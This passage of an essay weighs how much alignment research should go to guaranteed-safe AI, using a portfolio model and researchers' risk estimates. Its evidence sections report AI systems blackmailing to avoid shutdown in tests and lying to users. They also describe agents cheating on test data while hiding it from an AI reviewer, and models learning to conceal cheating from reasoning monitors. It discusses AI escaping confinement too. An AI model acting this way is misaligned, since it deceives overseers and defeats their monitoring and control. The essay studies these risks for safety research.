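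A funder who plans for an average world can miss this result. At a credence of 50 per cent, the correct share for guaranteed-safe AI is 38 per cent. But the average rate is 1.65 for the other methods and 0.6 for guaranteed-safe AI, so a funder who judged by those averages would give the other methods everything. The averages mislead because the other methods' high average comes from the moderate world, where a reasonable amount of work already removes most of the risk. A single cost-effectiveness score for each agenda, averaged over all possible worlds, can therefore be accurate and still produce a bad portfolio.

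The model covers only the moderate and hard worlds. How researchers divide their time makes little difference in the easy worlds or in those where alignment is too hard for anyone to solve, so these worlds each add a constant to the total risk, like the part of the risk in Jones's model that no spending removes. A constant doesn't affect the best value of x, and p must therefore be the probability of the hard world given that the world is either moderate or hard.

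Suppose someone gives the easy world 20 per cent, the moderate world 40, the hard world 20 and the worlds out of reach 20. The figure to put into the formula is the hard world's share of the moderate and hard worlds combined, which is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. The best share of effort for guaranteed-safe AI is then 18 per cent. Putting in 20 per cent would make it zero. People who quote a probability that alignment is "very hard" often combine the hard world with the worlds out of reach, but only the hard world is a reason for formal work.

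### Start-up costs and steep early returns

The model's weakest point is its assumption about the first few per cent of effort, which is where guaranteed-safe AI is now. If the first 10 per cent of all alignment effort went on tools like ARIA's and reduced risk only by making later work possible, the threshold would rise from 21 per cent to about 46 per cent. At that point the best share would jump from zero to about 35 per cent, and a small share would be worse than none. A funder who tried a 5 per cent share, saw no effect and gave up would learn very little about whether a 35 per cent share was worthwhile.

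Kitcher considers a similar case, in which a method makes slow progress until it has a critical mass of workers, then speeds up and finally levels off. If each method needs less than half of the workforce to reach its full potential, the community should divide. If a method would need everyone to do so, everyone should join the better one. Dasgupta and Maskin also exclude increasing returns from their case for parallel research. Kitcher adds that ambitious individuals may never reach the best split, because one person who leaves the popular method can't make the other one viable, whereas a laboratory director can by moving a whole group. ARIA has played roughly this role for formal work.

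Early returns could also be steeper than the model assumes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge reduces danger exponentially, as it does in this report, but half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share given to safety research. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

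Replacing x and 1 − x inside the model's exponentials with √x and √(1−x) removes the threshold. The first researchers in a neglected approach are then so productive that the best share at a credence of 20 per cent rises from zero to about 24 per cent. At a credence of 50 per cent, the best share is about 49 per cent. Complete specialisation is also no longer best when the world is known. Researchers certain of a hard world, for example, would leave about 8 per cent of effort with the other methods.

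At a credence of 20 to 40 per cent, the best share could be zero or several times the present one, depending on how returns change with effort, which nobody has measured. ARIA's spending fits the start-up case better, since a large part of its budget went on tools before anyone could use them for AI control. But once someone has paid a start-up cost, it is no longer a reason for others to avoid the field. If ARIA's tools prove usable, the next researcher may face something closer to the square-root case.

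### Unknown rates

The model also treats the rates as known. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) extended Koopman's theory because the exponential form, although fairly realistic for many military searches, has drawbacks elsewhere. Engler mentions prospecting for minerals and oil. The form may also fit research poorly, since nobody knows how much effort a solution will take. In a series of posts on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources. If the difficulty could span several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem. Returns then fall quickly at first but continue for much longer than they would under the exponential form.

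We can add some of this uncertainty to the model by letting the hard-world rate for guaranteed-safe AI be either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal probability, so that the average is still 1. The threshold stays at 21 per cent, because the value of the first unit of effort depends only on the average. Larger shares shrink, from 38 to about 30 per cent at a credence of 50 per cent, and from 62 to about 48 per cent at a credence of 70 per cent. This happens because extra effort matters only if the earlier effort failed, and failure is more likely when the rate is low. People who favour very large formal programmes therefore need to be confident about the rate as well as about the hard world.

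The formula describes a single decision, but funders can change their minds. In Koopman's search this makes no difference. Engler explains that a searcher who fails, updates the probabilities and then divides additional effort in the best way ends up with the same total split as one who planned all of it from the start. Research is more complicated because the difficulty of the problem is also unknown. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone dividing a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality, where a failure may mean either that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. A bad idea is a reason to switch approaches, but a hard problem may be just as hard for the alternative.

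### Is alignment a race to one answer?

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) argues that models like Kitcher's suit races with a definite finish, such as the race to find the structure of DNA. Weisberg and Muldoon think research groups more often pursue slightly different aims and build on each other's results, without knowing in advance where the important discoveries are. In their simulations of this kind of research, scientists who avoid approaches that others have already taken do far better than scientists who follow them, and a mixture of the two types is often best.

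Alignment has features of both. It resembles a race in that the world needs only one adequate way to control a dangerous system. But the agendas can help one another. Interpretability could give a verifier readable policies, and a theorem prover built for a gatekeeper might check arguments in a debate. The model leaves out this help. Including it would favour a mixture even if we knew which world we were in, and would reduce the loss from moving researchers.

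Two other assumptions favour the portfolio. Multiplying the failure probabilities treats the approaches as independent within each world. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that the value of several layers of protection depends on how far their failures overlap, and that a shared cause could defeat all of them. The model also assumes that developers will use either approach if it works. Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct structure when they see one, but a developer in a hard world may have a model trained into winning its evaluators' approval, and may conclude that prosaic methods have succeeded. A finished gatekeeper would then lower the risk only if the developer were willing to adopt a protection that seemed unnecessary, so its effective success rate in the hard world could be well below 1 even if the mathematics worked.

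## How likely are the worlds in which it would be needed?

The model needs a value for p, the credence in a hard world, but almost nobody publishes one. Researchers usually publish their p(doom) instead, which is the probability they give to an AI catastrophe such as human extinction. Either number can be high while the other is low.

P(doom) differs from the probability that prosaic methods, oversight and interpretability fail, partly because a catastrophe doesn't require misaligned AI. A group could use an obedient system to build a bioweapon or take over a country. The probability that those methods fail is still too broad for the model, because it includes worlds where formal methods would fail too. The model's p is the probability of the hard world, where those methods fail but formal methods would work, divided by the combined probability of the moderate and hard worlds.

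Two imaginary researchers show how far apart these numbers can be:

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 5% | 45% |
| Moderate world | 35% | 25% |
| Hard world | 5% | 25% |
| Out of reach | 55% | 5% |
| Prosaic methods, oversight and interpretability fail | 60% | 30% |
| Catastrophe from misaligned AI | 60% | 25% |
| p | 13% | 50% |
| Best share for formal work | 0% | 38% |

The catastrophe figures use the model's rates with no formal work, and assume that every easy world is safe and every world out of reach ends in catastrophe. The pessimist's figure is more than twice the optimist's, but the pessimist should put no effort into formal work, because a system that defeated the other methods would probably defeat a gatekeeper too. The optimist expects AI to turn out fine, but thinks that if it doesn't, proofs could well have helped.

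Because p is a ratio, it can be high even for someone with almost no hope. A person who assigns a probability of 2 per cent to the moderate world, 2 per cent to the hard world and 96 per cent to worlds out of reach has a p of 50 per cent, and should also put 38 per cent of effort into formal work. Doing so would lower the total risk by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### What informed people expect

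Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are close to certain that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* introduces AI as an extinction threat, starting from the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a person can. Dalrymple, who has argued with Yudkowsky about this, outlines Yudkowsky's reasoning in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. By his account, Yudkowsky thinks that a mind could have any of millions of coherent sets of values, and that nothing steers a powerful mind towards human ones. Yudkowsky also thinks that systems that single-mindedly maximise some outcome would defeat more restrained systems.

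This argument is mostly evidence for worlds that are out of reach. Yudkowsky has also argued that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement, and a gatekeeper is a kind of confinement. Near-certainty of doom is therefore weak evidence for a high p.

Several researchers at Anthropic think alignment is unsolved but tractable. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). The scale's levels include the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem. Hubinger considers current models pretty well aligned, and he would place alignment at the steam-engine level if the only remaining task were to remove bad behaviour that people can easily detect. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because researchers have not yet encountered the problems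 that would make it that hard.

Hubinger has estimated the probability of three ways that training could go wrong. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10 per cent chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and has since lowered this to 1–5 per cent. He gave a 10–15 per cent chance that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would accidentally select a misaligned persona. Current models show such personas, but these are easy to catch because the models write down their bad reasoning. More capable models might imitate a superintelligent schemer, which would be harder to catch.

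Hubinger's largest figure, 20–25 per cent, was for reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering money and influence. A model trained on enough of them might become an agent with lasting goals of its own, which would give it a reason to fake good behaviour until deployment. He still considers this the most worrying possibility, and in late 2025 he thought that developers had barely begun such training.

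If the three dangers are independent, these figures imply a 29–39 per cent chance that at least one is catastrophic. If they mostly overlap, the chance could be little more than 20–25 per cent. But this chance isn't p. Hubinger's remedies include interpretability, scalable oversight and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, but not formal verification. He argues that a more capable model can act better in tests without necessarily being better at hiding its thoughts from anyone inspecting its internal workings. If so, many of the worlds he calls Apollo-hard are moderate worlds, where an enormous effort on the existing agendas would succeed.

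Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more hopeful. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They could still read and understand its work. Leike admits that alignment today is on "easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman, and that overseeing superhuman ones is an unsolved problem.

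Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects other estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of p, because Amodei's may include risks from misuse and war, and Greenblatt's assumes much more coordination and investment in safety than there is now.

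The blogger Scott Alexander gives enough numbers in *My AI Opinions* (2026) to work out a rough upper limit. At the present level of safety effort, he gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He would give 50 per cent if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. If the AI doesn't want humans dead, he gives a 30 per cent chance that the future goes permanently wrong in some other way, for example through dictatorship or nuclear war. At the present level of effort, his total for all these outcomes is 44 per cent, more than half of which comes from the other causes.

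On these numbers, 50 per cent of worlds need no special effort and are roughly the easy ones. Present effort is enough in another 30 per cent, which are moderate. The remaining 20 per cent could be moderate, hard or out of reach. Even if all of them were hard, p would be 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. If half were hard and half out of reach, it would be 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. Alexander doesn't draw this conclusion, and he admits that he doesn't know enough about alignment techniques to fully understand their flaws.

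Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, is optimistic but gives no probability. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak's example is North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but today is poor and isolated. A misaligned AI surrounded by well-behaved AIs of similar strength would be in a similar position. If Barak is right, alignment can fail in some systems without a catastrophe, so his argument lowers p(doom) more than it lowers the chance that prosaic methods fail.

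Barak doesn't think AI safety will happen by default. Airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and AI developers will have much less time. He wants AI to follow detailed specifications with extremely high reliability, which sounds close to guaranteed-safe AI. But where a specification has gaps, he wants the AI to do what ordinary people would find reasonable, and nobody knows how to express that standard mathematically. He also doubts that interpretability will become reliable enough to monitor or steer AI. If he is right about interpretability, some worlds that seem moderately difficult to Hubinger are actually harder.

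### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was as committed to formal verification as anyone in the field. In 2022 his p(doom) was between 70 and 80 per cent. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By July his p(doom) was under 5 per cent, and he had left ARIA and taken up what he calls "alignment with awakening", which aims to make AI systems wise.

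Dalrymple once held a version of this hope. At eight he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He changed his mind after AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed an earlier version that had studied human games. He took this as a sign that an AI could become strategically brilliant without absorbing any human values, and turned to containment.

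From GPT-2 onwards, Dalrymple, known as davidad, talked to each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise, and for years he thought the answer was no. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to change his mind. His explanation is that AI developers found it most efficient to build capable systems by first training them on human writing, which teaches them nearly every human concept, including goodness. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a written dialogue between Vals and davidad from January 2026, discusses this idea at length. Dalrymple argues there that specifying good values for an AI trained from scratch by trial and error would be almost impossibly hard, but that a model that has already read human literature needs only a push in the right direction.

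He also relies on experiments in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single direction, so that training in one virtue strengthens others. On this account, training on human writing leaves a model slightly inclined towards good, and training guided by written principles strengthens that inclination. Rewarding a model only for passing tests weakens the inclination, because deception can be a way to pass. Dalrymple blames this kind of training for the frequent lies of OpenAI's o3, and expects companies to limit it because customers don't want a dishonest product.

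All this rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Dalrymple believes that sufficiently intelligent and reflective minds will tend to discover these truths, and considers this his main disagreement with Yudkowsky.

He divides the remaining risk among five possibilities, each with a probability of roughly 1 per cent. He could be wrong that AI converges on wisdom. Solar farms could crowd out the land people need for food. Someone could use AI to make a devastating biological weapon. A country could attack with an untested military AI. Two powerful but violent coalitions of AI systems could go to war. Only the first is mainly a failure of alignment as he understands it.

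A p(doom) below 5 per cent does not by itself make p low, because Dalrymple has moved most of his probability into easy worlds and p depends only on how the rest divides between moderate and hard ones. His answer to another question bears on p more directly. The Cognitive Revolution's host asked what would happen if researchers mastered every prosaic technique that works, and Dalrymple replied that they would "almost surely" get an aligned AI. That makes a hard world very unlikely, except that the techniques might arrive too late. Ideally, he would have the world pause for about 12 years to develop them.

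Dalrymple thinks it would be wrong for other people to update their views just because he is confident. He calls his evidence so empirical that "I can't even transfer the evidence", because much of it comes from his own long conversations with models. He suggests that people talk to the models themselves.

Lowering his probability of doom from 70–79 per cent to 5 per cent requires evidence roughly 45 to 70 times as likely if doom isn't coming as if it is. Nothing he cites from published research is nearly that strong, so most of the change must come from the conversations and his philosophy.

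Gabriel Alfour, who debated Dalrymple in January (Alfour and Davidad, *Dialogue*), doubts that such conversations are good evidence at all. Alfour argues that people who spend long hours with a model gradually train themselves on it, and that the model then amplifies the parts of their thinking that have least contact with reality. He also finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Dalrymple accepts that models still often try to deceive their users, and that he would once have been suspicious of anyone who regained faith in moral truth by talking to them.

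Some of his observations also count against a smooth trend. He considers Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction. Claude has behaved ruthlessly in simulated businesses, which he attributes to a training method that teaches it to treat tests as games, though he can't prove this. He also accepts that an AI doing months of work might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying its user, but he thinks many AI systems working together could outvote one that did.

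Still, Dalrymple's change of mind is some evidence. He gave up a view on which he had built ARIA's programme, and experts seldom do that without a reason. But part of his reason is unrelated to p. He has also stopped expecting rivals to slow down together, and he thinks formal tools will come too late to serve as the main defence.

The part of Dalrymple's case that others can check leads to a disagreement with Hubinger about how the market will affect alignment. Dalrymple still regards AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as proof that training for results from scratch can produce a cold, amoral optimiser. Hubinger most fears that enough training on long tasks will push language models in the same direction. Dalrymple expects the market to prevent this because misaligned products sell badly. Hubinger thinks the market will cause it, since an AI that can run a company would be so valuable.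 Dalrymple's argument works best for faults that customers notice, because a model that faked good behaviour could sell very well.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The most encouraging evidence is about behaviour that people can measure. Anthropic uses one AI to put a model in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent only by harming people, and another AI to judge what the model does. Leike reports that Claude became much better aligned by this measure between May and November 2025. A modest amount of new training material essentially eliminated one class of failure, which includes blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

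The models might simply have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked inside them to check, and found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. After the team removed the data, the model was less suspicious and behaved better. If the good behaviour were only an act, we would expect a less suspicious model to behave worse. However, Leike's team made little progress on important tasks whose results are hard to judge, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025.

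AI can now also do some of the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to fix one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip and built on one another's results. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

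For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents hadn't seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea for each one. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores.

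This is good evidence that developers can fix faults they can measure, and that AI will greatly reduce the effort required. If most dangerous faults turn out to be measurable, the world is probably moderate or easy. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks for them already existed, and they left out tasks that are hard to supervise, where a flawed result could pass unnoticed. In most of their experiments, the AI doing the research was also far more capable than the model it was fixing, whereas the overseer of a superhuman system would be less capable than the system.

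The agents didn't always follow the rules, either. The researchers caught and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and they may have missed more. Some agents used test data and hid this from the AI reviewer that approved their code.

OpenAI's research on models' written reasoning had a more worrying result. According to The Cognitive Revolution's host, training a model not to write down plans to cheat can help somewhat at first. But if the training tasks still reward cheating, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. It then behaves worse overall, and the cheating is much harder to detect.

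Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model was improving. Dalrymple blames crude rewards rather than training a model's reasoning as such. The result is a warning for systems stronger than today's, because training can damage a method of oversight while seeming to help. It does not show that the damage is unavoidable, and OpenAI plans to avoid putting this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning.

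Models also misbehave in ordinary use. The podcast's host says Greenblatt has complained that AI fakes tests and lies to him fairly often, and Alfour says in the debate with Davidad that models regularly try to deceive him for no good reason. Transformer reports that experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour have produced blackmail, deception and cheating.

Users' complaints don't give a failure rate, and experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour don't show how common it is elsewhere. In Hubinger's terms, these cases are still the easy version of the problem, because people noticed them. They suggest that a model can score well on alignment tests and still be dishonest in its work, and a more capable model could hide its dishonesty better. Not everyone has become more optimistic. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that this estimate is up from 3.38 per cent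 about a year earlier.

The evidence on both sides should move p only modestly, because a hard world could look much like a moderate one until AI surpasses its overseers. If the good test results had a 95 per cent chance of occurring in a moderate world and a 70 per cent chance in a hard one, someone who started with a p of 40 per cent should lower it to 33 per cent. The finding that models can learn to hide their cheating might raise it part of the way back. To move p much further, researchers would need evidence from tasks whose results people can't check directly. For instance, they could train a model to hide a fault and see whether overseers who don't know about it can find it.

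### The capability band

If the other methods fail, a gatekeeper might fail too. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore targets systems that are too capable for training, oversight and interpretability to be enough, but not so capable that a gatekeeper would fail as well. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann sets the upper limit at AI that can work out and exploit new physics. Such a system might find an effect that the world model leaves out, or a way to send signals out of its container that no engineer had thought to block.

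Dalrymple thinks this limit is far away. On The Cognitive Revolution, he estimates that a well-built container could hold even a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years. Physicists have tested their theories at energies and scales far beyond those that affect power grids or factories, so he doubts that any remaining surprises in physics would matter to them soon.

Guaranteed-safe AI needs a specification, which further narrows the range of worlds where it would make the difference. Dalrymple would confine the AI to jobs where people can reliably check what counts as a hazard, and preferably to problems with a single correct answer, which he estimates account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. If people could stay safe only by controlling AI that does open-ended work, such as running companies or advising governments, this approach would not be enough.

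AI could also pass through the band quickly. Alexander estimates the time from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs to AI that, with its own laboratories and factories, could achieve a century of technological progress in a year. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than two years and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than ten. The second kind of AI could be close to Ammann's limit. If AI reached that limit within two years, there would be little time for proofs to help, unless people used it to build a trustworthy successor.

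These limits cap p for any given probability of a moderate world. Suppose the easy world has a probability of 20 per cent and the moderate world 50 per cent, and the other methods fail in the remaining 30 per cent. If guaranteed-safe AI could work in all of those remaining cases, p would be 30 out of 50 + 30, or 38 per cent. If it could work in half of them, p would be 23 per cent, and if it could work in a quarter, 13 per cent. With the model's rates, the best share of effort would be 23 per cent in the first case, 3 per cent in the second and zero in the third.

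### A range for p

Nobody has measured the fraction of failures that fall inside the band, so any estimate of p includes a judgement about it. One half is a reasonable middle value. Dalrymple's view of containment supports a higher figure, while the narrow range of tasks people can specify and the chance of very fast progress support a lower one.

The chance that the other methods fail is also uncertain. Alexander's estimate of 20 per cent includes some worlds that more effort would save, so 15 per cent is a plausible low value. Hubinger's figures support about 30 per cent. A high value of 50 per cent allows for the possibility that training on long tasks is more dangerous than Hubinger thinks, or that interpretability is as unreliable as Barak fears.

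| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other methods fail | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of failures inside the band | one third | one half | three fifths |
| Easy world | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Moderate world | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Hard world | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Out of reach | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| p | 8% | 23% | 43% |

These estimates leave out Dalrymple's near-certainty that prosaic methods would work if mastered, and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that everything will fail. Each view depends on a claim about how very powerful minds acquire their goals, which experiments on current models can't yet settle.

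A defensible range for p is therefore about 10 to 40 per cent, with a middle value near 25. With the model's rates, the best share of effort for guaranteed-safe AI is zero if p is 10 per cent, about 6 per cent if p is 25 per cent, and 26 per cent if p is 40 per cent. The field now spends close to 6 per cent.

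## Should hard worlds count for more than their probability?

With p at 25 per cent, the best share of alignment effort for guaranteed-safe AI under the model is about 6 per cent, close to what it gets now. Some researchers would give it far more, because they think a hard world should count for more than its probability. In the model, doubling the odds of a hard world against a moderate one adds 20 percentage points to the best share, so a funder who counted hard worlds twice would go from 6 per cent to 26.

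A simpler rule weights each world by its probability. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* suggests dividing researchers according to credences about difficulty, so someone 75 per cent confident that alignment is hard would want 75 per cent of the labour to go to worst-case approaches. This is only a heuristic, to be adjusted for deadlines and for each researcher's strengths. It leaves out leverage, which is how much extra research would change the outcome in each world.

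### Leverage in three worlds

If alignment is easy, things go well whatever researchers do, so they should plan for worlds where their work could change the outcome. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports similar advice from Chris Olah, who favours any method that goes beyond current safety research, would not otherwise be tried, and lowers the risk in at least some scenarios.

Suppose the easy world has a probability of 20 per cent, the moderate world 60 and the hard world 20, which makes p 25 per cent. Guaranteed-safe AI gets 5 per cent of effort, and a donor offers to pay for one extra unit of research, equal to 1 per cent of the field's present effort. With the model's rates, the unit would lower the risk of catastrophe by these amounts:

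| | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the world | 20% | 60% | 20% | |
| Present risk | 0% | 5.7% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Reduction from a unit of other methods (points) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Reduction from a unit of guaranteed-safe AI (points) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The best use of a unit of effort in the hard world achieves about four times as much as the best use in the moderate world. But the moderate world is three times as likely, and the other methods also help a little in the hard one. On average, the two uses are almost equally good, as expected when the present share is close to the best one.

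The weighted averages already include leverage, so a funder who multiplies the odds of the hard world by four to account for leverage before using the formula counts it twice. The recommended share then rises from 6 to 46 per cent, and following it would raise total risk from 17.7 to 21.5 per cent. The constant 3.72 in the formula already accounts for leverage. With no formal work, the hard world is about 15 times as dangerous as the moderate one, but moving effort into formal work changes the exponent only a quarter as fast in the hard world, and a quarter of 15 is roughly 3.72.

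The point about easy worlds can also be counted twice. The formula's p excludes the easy world, which already raises the hard world's probability from 20 to 25 per cent.

*Timelines to what* (2026) does the accounting correctly for the related question of how much to prepare for AI's most important decisions coming early. It places 15 per cent of those decisions before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036. It then triples the weight of the early period, partly because fewer people would have time to act and partly because it is clearer which companies and politicians would matter, and divides the weight of the late period by three. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 100, the early period gets 44 per cent and the late period 13 per cent. Tripling the early weight again because few people are preparing for that period would raise it to 70 per cent.

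### Where the outcome is in the balance

Work doesn't always have more leverage in more dangerous worlds. Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a start-up whose founder takes no interest in security. The odds against the start-up building a secure product are a million to one. Good advice might cut them to 200,000 to one, which would multiply the chance of success by five but add only four in a million. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise another project's chance of success from 15 to 47 per cent.

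The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris applies this to alignment in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flat at both ends, progress matters most where the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. Research that improves the odds of success by a tenth lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points if the risk was 50 per cent, but by only 0.1 points if it was 1 or 99 per cent. Researchers should therefore aim at worlds where the risk is closer to 50 per cent, which are worse than optimists expect and better than pessimists expect.

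This favours moderate worlds only if their risk is closer to 50 per cent than the risk in hard worlds. The table puts the risk at 5.7 per cent in the moderate world and 71.5 per cent in the hard one, so the same improvement in the odds would reduce the risk nearly four times as much in the hard world. If the risks were 40 and 95 per cent instead, it would reduce the risk five times as much in the moderate world. The model also becomes much less favourable to formal work if the moderate world is more dangerous than it assumes. If putting all the effort into the other methods left a 14 per cent risk there instead of 5 per cent, the best share for formal work at a p of 25 per cent would fall to zero.

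Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a similar choice among five scenarios that differ in how much companies and governments are willing to do about safety. The risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent in Plan A to 75 per cent in Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. A table by Charbel-Raphael puts the total risk at 38 per cent, with Plan E contributing 11 points and Plan C only 5. Yet Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. Weighting each scenario by its probability and its leverage on a logistic curve supports the same choice, with 57 per cent of the weight on D, 21 on C and 14 on E. These scenarios differ in political will, not technical difficulty, but they show how a very bad world can contain much of the risk and still be a poor target.

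Leverage also depends on what success is worth. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, tests the claim that an early arrival of powerful AI deserves extra attention because it would be more dangerous and more neglected. Forethought multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future that follows. It estimates that this value is 30–50 per cent greater if AI automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Work on early scenarios must therefore reduce risk by correspondingly more to deserve equal attention.

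The model treats all successes as equal, which may overvalue success in hard worlds. Success there could mean a powerful AI confined to narrow, checkable jobs, with the problem of aligning a less restricted one still unsolved. If that outcome were worth four fifths as much as success in a moderate world, the best share when p is 25 per cent would again be zero.

### What worst-case thinking is for

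Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had mixed up two reasons for assuming the worst. One applies when an adversary is looking for weaknesses. If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, the AI will probably find one they miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions are disastrous, but that offers no protection because the AI is searching for them.

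The other reason applies when most of the possible results are bad, even though nobody is selecting for bad ones. Training adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score, which may produce a deceptive model even though training isn't designed to. If half the models it could produce are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned model is about half. So how common dangerous models are matters more than whether any exist.

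A gatekeeper's designers should plan for the worst case and assume that a hostile AI will find any gap in the world model. A funder should weigh scenarios by their probability, because nobody is choosing the difficulty of alignment to defeat the funder's plans. It makes sense to build the gatekeeper as if the AI were certainly hostile while giving that possibility only a 20 per cent chance when setting the budget.

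Worst-case assumptions can also make a solution more general. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, although usually nobody is, because a code that is secure against an eavesdropper also works without one. A commenter on Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one. These are good reasons to choose a pessimistic problem, but they support a larger budget only if the solution also works in easier worlds.

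In the model, guaranteed-safe AI has a rate of only 0.2 in the moderate world. If it carried over well enough for the rate to be 1 there too, the best share at a p of 25 per cent would rise from 6 to 20 per cent. It might carry over to power grids, but even its defenders don't expect it to carry over to open-ended conversation.

Some of Shlegeris's other reasons concern what to believe, such as that when there are many unlikely dangers, at least one may be likely to occur. His example is a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data, and he thinks there may be a hundred dangers about as plausible. If each had a probability of half a per cent and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 39 per cent. A gatekeeper is useful against such a collection because its proofs hold however the AI became dangerous, but it only protects against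 harms that would have to pass through it.

Shlegeris also credits Greenblatt with the point that people tend to be too optimistic about plans in general. Someone persuaded by this should raise p. Raising it from 25 to 35 per cent would lift the best share to 20 per cent. They would then have no reason left to give the hard world extra weight beyond its probability.

### Assuming the world where the work matters

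Researchers who think most worlds are lost sometimes decide to assume that they live in one where their plan can work, since otherwise nothing they do will matter. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) gives the best defence of a version of this, with an analogy from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game, and play as though one of them will come, however unlikely that is.

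Ladish was answering Yudkowsky, who had argued in his "death with dignity" essay that people should stay mentally in the world they believe is real. Yudkowsky worries that in practice people don't stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that if it is true they are doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it isn't. He thinks expected value could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption at most once. After several such assumptions, people are planning for a world that is almost certainly not real, and they have usually lost count of how many they have made.

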